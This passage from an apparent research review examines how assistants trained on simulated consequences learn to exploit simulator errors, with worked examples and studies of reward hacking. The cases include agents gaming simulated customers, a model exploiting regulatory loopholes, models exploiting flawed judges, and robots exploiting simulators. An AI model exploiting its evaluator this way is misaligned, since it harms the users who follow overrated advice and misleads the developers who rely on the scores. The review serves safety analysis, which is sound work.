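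This also holds for some recent models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses in 400 cases. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.56, close to the 0.6 in the example. By the same formula, when one model was wrong, another was also wrong about 60% of the time.

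Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the reference answers, since accurate models will all be marked wrong when the reference is wrong. If models made independent errors on 5% of cases and 3% of the references were wrong, the models' measured errors would still have a correlation of about 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong references made little difference, but they tested this on much less accurate models, for which wrong references would matter less.

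Unlike these studies, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked models to predict events. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions from Metaculus and found an average error correlation of 0.77. This figure overstates how many mistakes the models share. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), so two forecasters who correctly give every coin toss a 50% chance have perfectly correlated errors. The models were also given only the question and some background, so they all lacked the same news.

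### Favouring their own outputs

If the assistant and the simulator are the same model, the simulator might also favour the assistant's answers because they resemble its own. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that leading models of the time preferred their own texts, and that models better at recognising their own texts had a stronger preference for them. But a good model should often prefer its own answers to a weaker model's, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that early studies didn't separate this from bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) also criticises studies in which the same models wrote and judged the texts, because each judge then rates a different set of competitors.

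These studies mostly concern ratings of quality. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested predictions of an outcome, whether a code change written by a model would solve a software problem. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own changes 23 points more likely to succeed than another model family's, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's changes 19 points more likely to succeed than its own. Both models gave GPT's changes the better odds, and those changes did succeed more often (35%, against 22% for Gemini's), so a real difference in quality could explain much of the gap. There is good evidence that some models overrate the quality of their own texts, but very little that they predict better consequences for their own advice than for other advice.

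### Expecting plans to work

The same experiment shows a much clearer error, which is that models expect too much success. Kaddour and colleagues gave each of three models 100 software tasks and then had the same model review the result:

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

This optimism was also common to all three models' predictions. Before seeing any solution, the models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

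Optimism is more harmful than errors that are as often too low as too high, because it doesn't average out. Suppose someone asks whether to open a bakery that has a 35% chance of surviving. A surviving bakery is worth 1, a failed one 0, and keeping their current job 0.5. If the assistant and the simulator both put the chance at about 70%, the assistant will recommend the bakery and the simulator will confirm the advice. Collecting more comparisons only makes the assistant more likely to repeat that advice.

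Two other papers found similar optimism in models' predictions about their own work. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model tested overestimated how many of 1,140 short coding tasks it would solve, although the more capable Claude models did so less. In *BAGEN* (2026), models estimated partway through a task how much of their budget they would still need. Their estimates were too low more often than too high in all 20 combinations of model and environment.

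A consequence simulator must predict how someone else's plan will turn out, which often depends on other people. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out at the same time. A small model trained on past games predicted the next position exactly in 65.1% of cases when it had everyone's orders, but in only 20.8% when it had one player's. Ni and colleagues also found that language models used as simulators overestimated how often plans would succeed. The person opening the bakery similarly depends on a landlord, a bank and any competitors, none of whom has agreed to the plan.

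The training data may be another cause. *MiraBench* (2026), which tests models that generate video of robots at work, describes a case where a real robot failed to lift a milk carton but the model showed it succeeding. The paper attributes this to training mostly on successful attempts. Written accounts of careers and businesses may also overrepresent success, since people who succeed are probably more likely to write about it. If so, an assistant and a simulator trained on the same accounts would both be too optimistic.

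### Optimism or flattery

A model might also predict success because the person asking hopes for it. Removing the person's hopes from the prompt would reduce this flattery but not optimism. Flattery is an unlikely explanation for the coding results, because the reviewing models had no user with a stake in the answer.

*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested the difference more directly by describing a plan as belonging to "a person", "you" or "your friend". The choice of wording changed the two models' scores by less than two points. This is only weak evidence against flattery, because none of the wordings shows what answer the user wants.

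Their main result is less informative about optimism than it appears. Cho and Koshiyama asked 16 models for the percentage chance of success in 60 scenarios and, separately, for the chance of failure. They scored each model by

success − (100 − failure),

and called it optimistic if the score was positive, as it was for 14 of the 16. But this score is just the two percentages added together, minus 100. A consistent optimist who always answers 80% for success and 20% for failure scores 0, while a model that answers 40% and 70% scores +10, despite expecting failure. GPT-5.4-mini scored +13.1 because it gave success an average chance of 57.3% and failure 55.8%.

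The scores show that most of these models give too high a probability to whichever outcome the question mentions. This agrees with Spiro's finding that all three models overestimated the chance of "Yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, because "Yes" can be a bad outcome as well as a good one. A simulator asked only whether a plan will succeed may therefore overestimate its chances. Asking about failure as well and scaling the two answers to add up to 100% would correct this (GPT-5.4-mini's average for success would fall to 50.7%), but it would not correct a simulator that is consistently optimistic.

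### Using a different model family

The most obvious remedy is to build the simulator on a different model from the assistant. In the shopping experiments, simulating with the assistant's own model worked almost as well as using a larger one, but the simulator probably only had to look up facts there. When the simulator has to forecast, a different model should catch more mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.68 between forecasts by the same model and 0.40 between models from four different families. In the example with 10% errors, lowering the correlation from 0.68 to 0.40 would reduce the share of mistakes the simulator confirms from 71% to 46%.

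Using a simulator from a different company than the assistant may not reduce the errors they share. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different companies (0.42) as between three of Google's (0.40). One likely reason is that developers all train on large parts of the public internet, so models from every company can learn a false claim that is common there. Spiro found some support for this explanation. Human forecasts made before ChatGPT's release were too high on roughly the same topics as the models' forecasts, though the comparison covered only five topics.

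Later stages of training could also make models more alike. Goel and colleagues found that similarity increased more strongly with capability in models trained to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further on preferences, the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. The cause of the similarity is still unclear. Shared training text could explain it, but this hasn't been tested.

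A less capable model's errors are more independent of a leading model's, but it also makes more of them. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones was only 0.07, but the leading models were wrong in 11% of cases and the small ones in 34%. Allowing for the different error rates, a small model used to check a leading model's answers would miss about 43% of the mistakes, compared with 48% for a leading model from another company, but it would also dispute about a third of the correct answers, compared with 6%.

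Developers can choose an assistant and a simulator that share fewer errors by testing both models on cases with known answers, instead of relying on the models' names. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

### Hiding the assistant's reasoning

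A convincing explanation can make a simulator overconfident. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' examples, a model gave a task a 45% chance of success because the right setting would be hard to find. After seeing a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. Across all tasks, the models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before they saw the solution than after. In random pairs of one success and one failure, Claude gave the success the higher estimate 64% of the time before seeing the solution and 55% after. All three models got worse, but the differences were too small to be statistically significant.

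A simulator of advice must see the assistant's answer to predict what the person does, but it can predict what happens next without seeing the conversation, as Liang and colleagues suggest for RLHS. This would not help in the pension example, because the simulator learned the false tax rule from its own training data. It also doesn't remove optimism, since Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 99% before it saw any solution.

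### Asking the simulator to argue for failure

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing models to look for bugs before estimating the chance of success. The share of failed solutions that were given at least a 70% chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. For example, the ordinary review gave a one-line change that later failed an 85% chance. The critical review gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would discard the new information.

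Lower estimates help training only if they change the order of the answers. For GPT, the critical prompt lowered the estimates for successes and failures by almost the same amount (11 and 12 points), so a simple correction of the probabilities could have had the same effect. For Claude, it lowered them by 8 points for successes and 16 for failures, and for Gemini by 5 and 18. Larger drops for failures would improve the ranking, but neither difference was statistically significant.

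A simulator is best at finding failures when the evidence is in front of it, as it was in the code. If asked how the pension withdrawal could go wrong, it might mention lower income in retirement but miss the tax, because it has learned that there isn't any. It would have to look up the current rule to find that mistake.

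## How training exploits the simulator's errors

An assistant that starts with the correct tax rule can still learn to recommend early pension withdrawals if the simulator has the rule wrong. Whenever the assistant happens to suggest a withdrawal, even if it rarely does, the simulator predicts a good outcome and training makes the suggestion more frequent. This is simulator exploitation, learning behaviour that scores well because the simulator is wrong about it.

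Even if the simulator's prompt leaves out the conversation, as Liang and colleagues suggest it should, the assistant still chooses what to recommend, and training moves it towards recommendations that the simulator overrates. High average accuracy doesn't prevent this either. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* points out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one step that a policy learns to reach repeatedly.

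### Choosing the best of many answers

Selection exaggerates scores even without any training. Suppose an assistant writes 100 answers to the same question, all worth exactly 0.5, and the simulator's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average score will be close to 0.5, but the highest will be about 0.75. The overrating of the top answer grows slowly with the number of answers:

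| Equally good answers | Average overrating of the top one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 16 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 |

When the answers differ in quality, picking the top one helps, but its score still exaggerates the benefit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this, which in simplified notation is

overrating = (1 − h) × σ × κ.

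Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, κ is the expected maximum of that many draws from a standard normal distribution (about 2.5 for 100 draws), and h is the share of the scores' variance that comes from real differences. If the true values of the 100 answers also have a standard deviation of 0.1, then σ is 0.14 and h is 0.5. The top answer scores about 0.35 above the average, but its true value is only about 0.18 above the average.

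Hu and Tang measured the effect in language models that rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. After several rounds, the models scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those questions than on others when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. After the first round, most rewrites made the models perform worse.

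A harmful change can pass such a test by luck. If a change makes an assistant worse by 0.1 and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases the test shows an average gain of 0.05, which is 0.15 too high.

A simulator that agrees well with reality overall may still be bad at choosing between answers. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) explains that choosing the best of several answers depends on ranking the answers to a single request. For example, a simulator might get a good overall score by correctly predicting that people with savings fare better than people without, yet do no better than chance at finding the answer that helps a particular person.

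### From selection to training

Reinforcement learning repeats this selection thousands of times. In a common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the assistant writes several answers to the same message, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Random errors in the scores largely cancel over many steps, because a kind of answer that gets a lucky score in one step may get an unlucky one in the next. But if the simulator overrates every answer that recommends a withdrawal, the errors add up, and training keeps pushing the assistant towards recommending withdrawals.

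The formula for the best trade-off between reward and the drift penalty gives an idea of how far this can go. Suppose ordinary answers to a question are worth 0.5, both in the simulation and in reality. In 1% of its answers, the assistant recommends a withdrawal, which is worth 0.7 in the simulation but only 0.4 in reality. After training with a penalty of strength β, the averages are:

| | Answers recommending a withdrawal | Average simulated value | Average real value |
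|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| β = 0.05 | 36% | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| β = 0.02 | 99.6% | 0.70 | 0.40 |

With the weaker penalty, a mistake in one answer out of 100 becomes nearly the only answer the assistant gives.

The version of RLHS that Liang and colleagues tested gives the assistant less opportunity to search for the simulator's errors, because they ran no simulations during fine-tuning. With DPO, the assistant could learn only from errors already in the recorded comparisons. With PPO, the reward model may have learned the simulator's errors from those comparisons, and it adds errors of its own.

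### Which errors an assistant learns

The formula multiplies by an answer's old probability, so if the assistant never gives an answer, its probability stays at zero however much the simulator overrates it. Training can teach the assistant to exploit an error only if the error affects answers the assistant sometimes gives and raises their reward.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this idea on language models used as judges, not on consequence simulators. The judges marked answers to maths problems as correct or incorrect, and these verdicts were the only reward used to train a small model. Lyu and colleagues examined 14 flaws in such judges, each a kind of worthless answer that they sometimes accept, such as a bare claim to be correct. Before training, they measured how often the small model gave each kind of answer and how often the judge accepted it. They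 call the product of these two rates the flaw's exposure.

For example, suppose a judge accepts one flaw 90% of the time, but the model produces it in only 0.3% of answers. The judge accepts another flaw 30% of the time, and the model produces it in 4% of answers. With 256 answers per training step, as in the study, the first flaw is rewarded about 0.7 times per step and the second about 3.1 times, so the model should learn the flaw that the judge accepts less often.

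The results fit this prediction. In the 12 of 36 main runs where the model learned to exploit a flaw, the first flaw it exploited always had the highest exposure. That flaw had the judge's highest acceptance rate in only 6 of the 12 runs, and was the one the model had produced most often in only 2. A judge's accuracy was also a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. On hard problems, the model exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs, and the less accurate one in only one of three.

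Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. A rewarded answer has more influence when few others in its group of eight earn a reward, and a worthless answer that was accepted had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems as on easy ones. The same could happen with advice to a person who has no good options. If most answers lead to poor simulated outcomes, one that the simulator wrongly treats as a solution could have more influence.

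Lyu and colleagues added these flaws to the original model's training examples because the model had produced them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Three comparison runs without the additions showed no exploitation. The study is therefore better evidence of which flaw a model will find first than of how often models find one. A consequence simulator also gives graded predictions, not a verdict of right or wrong, and nobody has tested whether the same product predicts which of its errors an assistant will learn.

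### Why wrong rankings are hard to avoid

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines whether a simulator can be wrong and still be safe to train against. It defines an exploitable simulator as one that reverses the true ranking of at least one pair of policies.

According to the main theorem, a simulator inverts at least one pair of policies unless it gives every policy the same value or puts them all in exactly the right order. The theorem assumes that the choice of policy matters in reality, and that the set of policies contains some policy together with every policy that differs from it only by small changes in the probabilities of its actions.

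The proof is based on the effects of such small changes. Suppose recommending withdrawals slightly more often raises an assistant's simulated value and lowers its real value. The assistants before and after the change are then an inverted pair. Such pairs can be ruled out only if every small change that raises simulated value also raises real value, whatever the assistant is like to begin with. The paper proves that this is possible only if the simulator already ranks all the policies correctly.

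The problem remains even among the good policies that training is supposed to produce, because the theorem also holds for the set of policies whose value is within any fixed distance of the best.

However, the theorem does not establish how many pairs the simulator inverts, how serious the inversions are, or whether training will exploit them. A simulator can be exploitable in this sense and still be useful. For example, the learned models that Ariq and Ahmad tested on walking and running figures did not rank all 45 policies perfectly, but they came close.

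### How this relates to reward hacking

Reward hacking is a better-known problem, in which a policy scores well because the reward measures the wrong thing. Joar Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 as a case where two reward functions, rather than two models of the world, rank a pair of policies in opposite orders.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that whenever a wrong simulator reverses the ranking of two policies, a wrong reward in the real world could have reversed it too. Suppose policy B scores higher than policy A in the simulator but lower in reality. Rewarding the actions that B takes more often than A does would also rank B above A, without any error about consequences.

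If an evaluator scores only the tone of an answer, errors in the simulator cannot change how answers are ranked, but the assistant can still learn to be charming instead of helpful. With simulated hindsight, an assistant may exploit both the simulator's predictions and the evaluator's judgement of them, so correcting one does not fix the other.

Choosing from a short list of already trained assistants, instead of training one, is also less reassuring for simulators than for rewards. Under mild conditions, every finite list has some imperfect but informative reward that ranks no two assistants in the wrong order. The paper gives a counterexample showing that the same conditions don't guarantee this for simulators.

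### The safe horizon

Since small inversions may not matter, the paper also works out when large ones are impossible. It sets a tolerance, ε, and counts an inversion only if the simulator and reality each separate the two policies by more than ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and δ is the largest total variation distance between the simulated and real probabilities of the next state. No inversion exceeds the tolerance if the effective horizon is at most

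H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With a tolerance of 1, which is the most that a single step can earn, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. For δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 1 + 10 = 11 steps. Some other values are:

| Largest distance per step (δ) | Safe horizon, tolerance 0.1 | Safe horizon, tolerance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 10.6 | 32.6 |
| 0.01 | 3.7 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

These horizons are short for advice about a career or a mortgage. If each step is a month, a simulator with a distance of 0.01 is safe for less than a year. An effective horizon of 24 months would require a distance below about 0.002.

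The distance must also stay that low in every situation, including rare ones. If the simulated and real outcomes don't overlap at all in even one situation, δ is 1 and the safe horizon falls to 2 steps. A language model that simulates people's lives will almost certainly be badly wrong about some situation, so the formula can guarantee very little about such a model. But the formula describes the worst simulator with a given δ, and a typical one may be much better, so exceeding the safe horizon doesn't mean that a large inversion exists.

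The results also assume a finite number of states and actions. This is a lesser obstacle for language models, since there are only finitely many texts up to a given length. The assumption that the assistant sees the full state is more serious, because a real adviser doesn't know the person's savings or their employer's plans. The paper leaves such cases to future work.

Another gap in the inversion theorem is that the policies a language model can represent may not be a rich enough set. The model has far fewer parameters than there are possible conversations, so it can't make every small change in its answers independently. Any adjustment it can make that helps in simulation and harms in reality still produces an inversion, but the theorem no longer guarantees that such an adjustment exists.

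### Assistants trained with simulated users

*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an experiment in which an agent seems to have learned the habits of a simulated customer. The agent handled customer service tasks and was rewarded for leaving the company's database in the correct state, so only the customer was simulated. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, with very predictable replies in one run and more varied replies in another.

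The agent trained with the predictable customer earned higher rewards and reached them sooner. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, that agent's score on shopping tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, while its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high. The agent trained with varied replies earned lower rewards during training, but its score with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved and eventually passed the first agent's.

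*LOGIGEN* suggests that the first agent had learned phrases that drew hints or favourable replies from DeepSeek-V3.2. The scores fit that explanation but don't identify the phrases. GPT-4.1 was also simulating a customer, so the test shows only that the skill didn't carry over to a different simulator.

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with different simulated users, then tested the trained assistants with people. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user. Another was the same model after fine-tuning on messages real people had sent to OpenAI's chatbots. In every case, two other language models scored the conversations, and the scores were the reward.

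Afterwards, 283 people worked on a blog post, a creative text or a personal statement with two assistants side by side, choosing the better reply at each turn. The table shows the models' scores out of 100 and the people's choices:

| Assistant | Score with role-played user | Score with fine-tuned user | How often people chose it over the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
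| Trained with role-played user | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Trained with fine-tuned user | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with the role-played user raised the assistant's score by 20 points with that user and by 12 points with the fine-tuned one, but people did not like it any more than before. The same models scored the assistant in training and in these tests, so the 12-point gain may partly reflect what those models tend to score highly. On a separate benchmark with different judges, this assistant beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time, so the training probably improved it slightly.

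The two trained assistants scored almost the same with the role-played user (88.5 and 88.7), but people chose the one trained with the fine-tuned user 57.3% of the time. This is a milder failure than the one in *LOGIGEN*, because people didn't prefer the untrained assistant and so the ranking wasn't clearly reversed.

More realistic instructions for the role-played user, including real opening messages and a range of personalities, raised the win rate on the benchmark from 55.4% to 61.3%. Using a larger model to play the user brought no significant further gain, but with fine-tuned users, a larger model raised the win rate from 68.4% to 75.0%. These results are more encouraging for fine-tuning than those of Zhou and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned simulators resembled people less than the best general models did. The two studies used different tasks, and a simulator may be useful for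 training even if it doesn't closely resemble people in every respect.

### Loopholes in simulated rules

The simulated users in these experiments only had to continue a conversation. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on predicted consequences. It read a set of rules and a scoring system, then wrote a plan. Gemini 3 Flash, which did not change during training, identified the actions in the plan, predicted their effects from a hidden description of how the setting worked, and calculated the score.

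Of the 72 settings, 32 came from real regulations with loopholes that authorities later closed by amendment. Liu and colleagues removed those amendments and did not tell the model to look for loopholes. On average, the trained model's plans used loopholes matching 61% of the removed amendments, compared with 54% for the same number of plans sampled without training. In one setting, which rewarded cheap air travel, the model advised looking for tickets with a stop at the real destination and skipping the last flight.

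If the simulator correctly predicts that a loophole will save the traveller money, the scoring system is at fault for ignoring the purpose of the rule. This is reward hacking, and a perfect simulator wouldn't prevent it. Likewise, an assistant trained only on its user's simulated finances could learn to recommend steps that benefit the user at other people's expense.

Liu and colleagues therefore checked whether the model had exploited the rules or the simulator. They took 441 pairs of plans written for the same prompt, one that had scored points and one that hadn't, and asked the model which would score higher. It was right 53.7% of the time, hardly better than chance. Its accuracy was 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so it tended to favour the plan it saw first. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the loopholes are not just products of the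 simulator's preferences.

This is weak evidence, because a model can exploit a simulator without being able to predict its scores. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring plans more probable whether or not the model can explain why they scored well. The models in Lyu and colleagues' study only had to produce a flawed answer and receive a reward for it.

The match with real amendments is better evidence, since plans that only exploited the simulator's mistakes would seldom coincide with loopholes that regulators had closed. It isn't conclusive, because the settings were built around known loopholes and the model may have read about them. People also checked the simulator's lists of the actions in the plans, and accepted them in 89.8% of their judgements. They did not check whether those actions would have had the predicted effects in reality.

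### Were the high scores earned?

Some gains from simulated training carry over to people. The assistant trained with Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned user was better in real conversations, and Liang and colleagues' participants made better purchases with an assistant trained using simulated hindsight. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also reports higher satisfaction scores for assistants trained with several versions of a simulated user than for the untrained assistant.

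Other gains are harder to interpret. In *LOGIGEN*'s main result, its training method nearly doubled the score of a 32-billion-parameter model, from 40.7% to 79.5%. But DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may be specific to that simulated customer. The same problem is easier to see in robotics. *WoVR* (2026) shows a learned simulator depicting a successful grasp where the real robot fails.

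The evidence so far suggests that simulated scores usually exaggerate real improvements, especially when the simulated person is predictable or has little basis in real behaviour. It doesn't show how often training makes advice worse. None of these experiments trained an assistant on uncertain consequences, such as those of a career change, and then followed real people to see what happened.

### Warning signs

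The most direct sign of exploitation is a simulated reward that keeps rising after the observed benefit levels off or starts to fall. In the withdrawal example, the simulated value rises from 0.50 to 0.70 while the real value falls to 0.40. A developer who sees only the simulated value can't distinguish exploitation from success.

Developers can get an earlier warning by testing the assistant with a simulator that wasn't used in its training. A gap between the two simulators' scores is a reason to suspect exploitation. *LOGIGEN* found gaps this way, as did Suh and colleagues. But if the second simulator contains the same false tax rule, it will give withdrawals the same high scores, so the absence of a gap is only weak evidence against exploitation.

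Rerunning the original simulator on new cases can show whether a score was lucky. Hu and Tang found that testing the first and last versions on 64 questions not used in selection removed the exaggeration on average, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Retesting doesn't reveal the simulator's consistent errors, because it will make them on the new cases too.

It is also suspicious if the assistant begins to recommend pension withdrawals to people in very different situations. Someone should then check the tax rule, even if every simulated outcome looks plausible. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest looking first at errors that affect advice the assistant already gives fairly often. Blocking only the worst flaw may not be enough. When they made the judge reject the flaw that a model had learned first, the model learned a different one, with a delay of only 10 to 20 training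 steps.

For many kinds of advice, the benefit can't be observed early enough to serve as a warning. Fine-tuning can finish within days, and many people may have followed the advice before anyone knows how it turned out.

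## What robotics learned from training in imperfect simulators

Robotics researchers encountered simulator exploitation decades before anyone trained an assistant on simulated advice. Trial and error on a real robot is slow and can be dangerous, so researchers often train the control program in a simulator first. The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when that program then runs a real robot. It may take years to find out that career advice was bad, but the sim-to-real gap usually shows within seconds, so researchers could try many remedies and test them on real robots.

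### How robots exploited their simulators

In 1992 the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it nearly certain that programs that worked well on simulated robots would fail completely on real ones. Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, put this to the test in 1995 with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot less than six centimetres wide. They measured how its motors and sensors behaved, built a simulator from the measurements, and used artificial evolution to develop small neural networks that avoided obstacles or drove towards a lamp. Real sensors and motors vary at random, so the researchers ran the simulator with no such noise, with the amount they had measured, and with twice that amount. They then ran the networks on the real robot and scored how well its behaviour matched the simulation, out of 10:

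| | No noise | Measured noise | Double noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 6.2 | 8.0 | 6.8 |
| Seeking light | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.4 |

The scores are subjective and each is an average over only five networks, but individual failures show what went wrong. One network trained without noise circled the simulated room forever by always turning exactly 90 degrees. The real robot's turns were never exact, and because the network was blind on one side, the robot hit things. Another network, trained with double noise, relied on random jumps in its sensor readings to move forward. On the real robot, it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

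Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) describes the same problem in a simulator that is more like a language model, a neural network trained on recordings. The recordings came from 10,000 rounds of a video game in which the player dodges fireballs. An agent trained inside the network's version of the game found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish in mid-air. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the simulator's temperature, a setting that controls how random its predictions are. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100:

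| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The agents with nearly perfect simulated scores did no better in the real game than moving at random, which scored 210. At the lowest temperature, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. A language model has a similar fault if it writes only typical outcomes and so leaves out the uninsured loss.

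More randomness doesn't reliably improve language models' predictions, and Kuric and colleagues found that it barely helped them predict people's clicks. The right amount also has to be determined from real-world results. Jakobi and colleagues measured it on the robot, and Ha and Schmidhuber found the best temperature by comparing scores in the real game.

### Varying the simulator

Domain randomisation changes the simulator at random throughout training, so that the real world will seem like one more variation. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) used it to train a network that locates objects on a table from a camera image. The simulated images were not meant to look realistic. The objects, table and floor had random colours and patterns, and the lighting, camera position and number of other objects varied too. On real images,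 the network was accurate to about 1.5 cm on average, and a robot using this method picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

The training helps only with conditions that the simulator varies. When Tobin and colleagues left clutter out of the training images, the average error on cluttered real tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Accuracy also fell considerably when they used fewer than 1,000 textures.

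The counterpart for advice is to vary the simulated people and their circumstances, such as their savings, patience and job security. In the mortgage example, "buy, unless your job is at risk" scored higher than "buy" only if some of the simulated people had insecure jobs. The results of *LOGIGEN* and of Suh and colleagues suggest that variety helps.

Tobin and colleagues could use unrealistic colours because an object's colour doesn't affect where it is. A person's savings do affect which advice is best, so the simulator needs realistic proportions as well as variety. If half the simulated people can't pay next month's rent, but only one in ten real users can't, the assistant will learn to give advice that is too cautious for most users. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) explains that engineers usually calibrate a simulator first, so that its random versions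 cover the variation in the real world. Variety also doesn't correct errors that all the versions share. If a language model wrongly treats pension withdrawals as tax-free, it will repeat that error for everyone it simulates, however varied they are.

### Fitting the simulator to real data

System identification means adjusting a simulator until it matches measurements. Jakobi and colleagues fitted equations for the Khepera's wheels and sensors this way. Tobin and colleagues warn that the process is slow and error-prone, and that it can't capture effects the simulator doesn't model, such as wear. Researchers can also combine it with randomisation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes earlier work that adjusted the range of random variation step by step to make a robot behave the same way in simulation and reality.

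A language model can learn from records of what people did and what happened next. *AlignUSER* (2026), for example, trains simulated users of recommendation systems to predict the next page and choose the actions people chose.

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) rewards a model directly for predicting what its actions lead to. The model acts in a text environment, which provides a record of each action and the real next state. It then practises predicting those states. A second model converts the predicted and real states into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and a prediction earns 1 if the two are close enough and 0 otherwise. Because the same model also carries out tasks, the paper measures the benefit as a success rate:

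| | Before training | After rewards for format only | After rewards for accurate predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 13.0% | 15.1% | 32.6% |
| Customer service (τ² Bench) | 31.9% | 32.2% | 38.8% |

Rewarding only the format of the predictions hardly helped, so most of the gain came from learning what the actions do. When a large language model graded the predictions with partial credit, the success rate on household tasks fell to 3.6%, well below the untrained model's. The paper found that this judge sometimes rewarded predictions that exploited it. A simulator can therefore exploit its evaluator during training, just as an assistant can exploit the simulator.

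These results don't show that the method would produce a good simulator of advice. The trained model itself acted in the environment, and nobody trained a separate assistant on its predictions. A language model also plays the customers in τ² Bench, so the replies the model learned to predict were themselves simulated. Embeddings might also miss a decisive detail, since a letter approving a loan can be almost identical to one refusing it. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text simulators, considers training them with rewards noticeably less mature than training them to reproduce recorded text.

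### Comparing several simulators

Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, used learned models to train simulated figures to swim, run and walk, with a standard physics program standing in for reality. With a single learned model, a swimmer's predicted score rose while its score in the physics program fell. They therefore trained an ensemble of several models on the same data and picked one at random to predict each step, which made it harder for the policy to exploit any one model's errors. They also stopped a round of training soon after fewer than 70% of the models predicted an improvement, then collected new data. The method performed as well as algorithms that use no learned model, with about a hundredth of the data.

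Simply averaging the models' predictions worked less well, and one running figure got worse late in training. The pension example shows how an average can mislead. Suppose five simulators evaluate an assistant's recommendation to withdraw money early, and ordinary advice is worth 0.5. Two of them have the wrong tax rule and value the withdrawal at 0.7, while three have the right rule and value it at 0.4. The average is

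(2 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.4) / 5 = 0.52,

so training on the average would still favour withdrawals. But only 40% of the simulators predict an improvement, which is below the 70% threshold.

To apply this to text, developers would have to compare the probabilities that simulators give each outcome instead of comparing single stories. Two simulators that both correctly give a start-up a 50% chance of survival will still write different endings half the time.

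Agreement among language models is also weaker evidence than agreement among Kurutach and colleagues' models. Those models differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. These differences were enough because policies exploited situations with little data, where the models were likely to guess differently. Language models' errors are strongly correlated, so all five simulators might have the wrong tax rule and approve the withdrawal.

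### Penalties for unfamiliar situations

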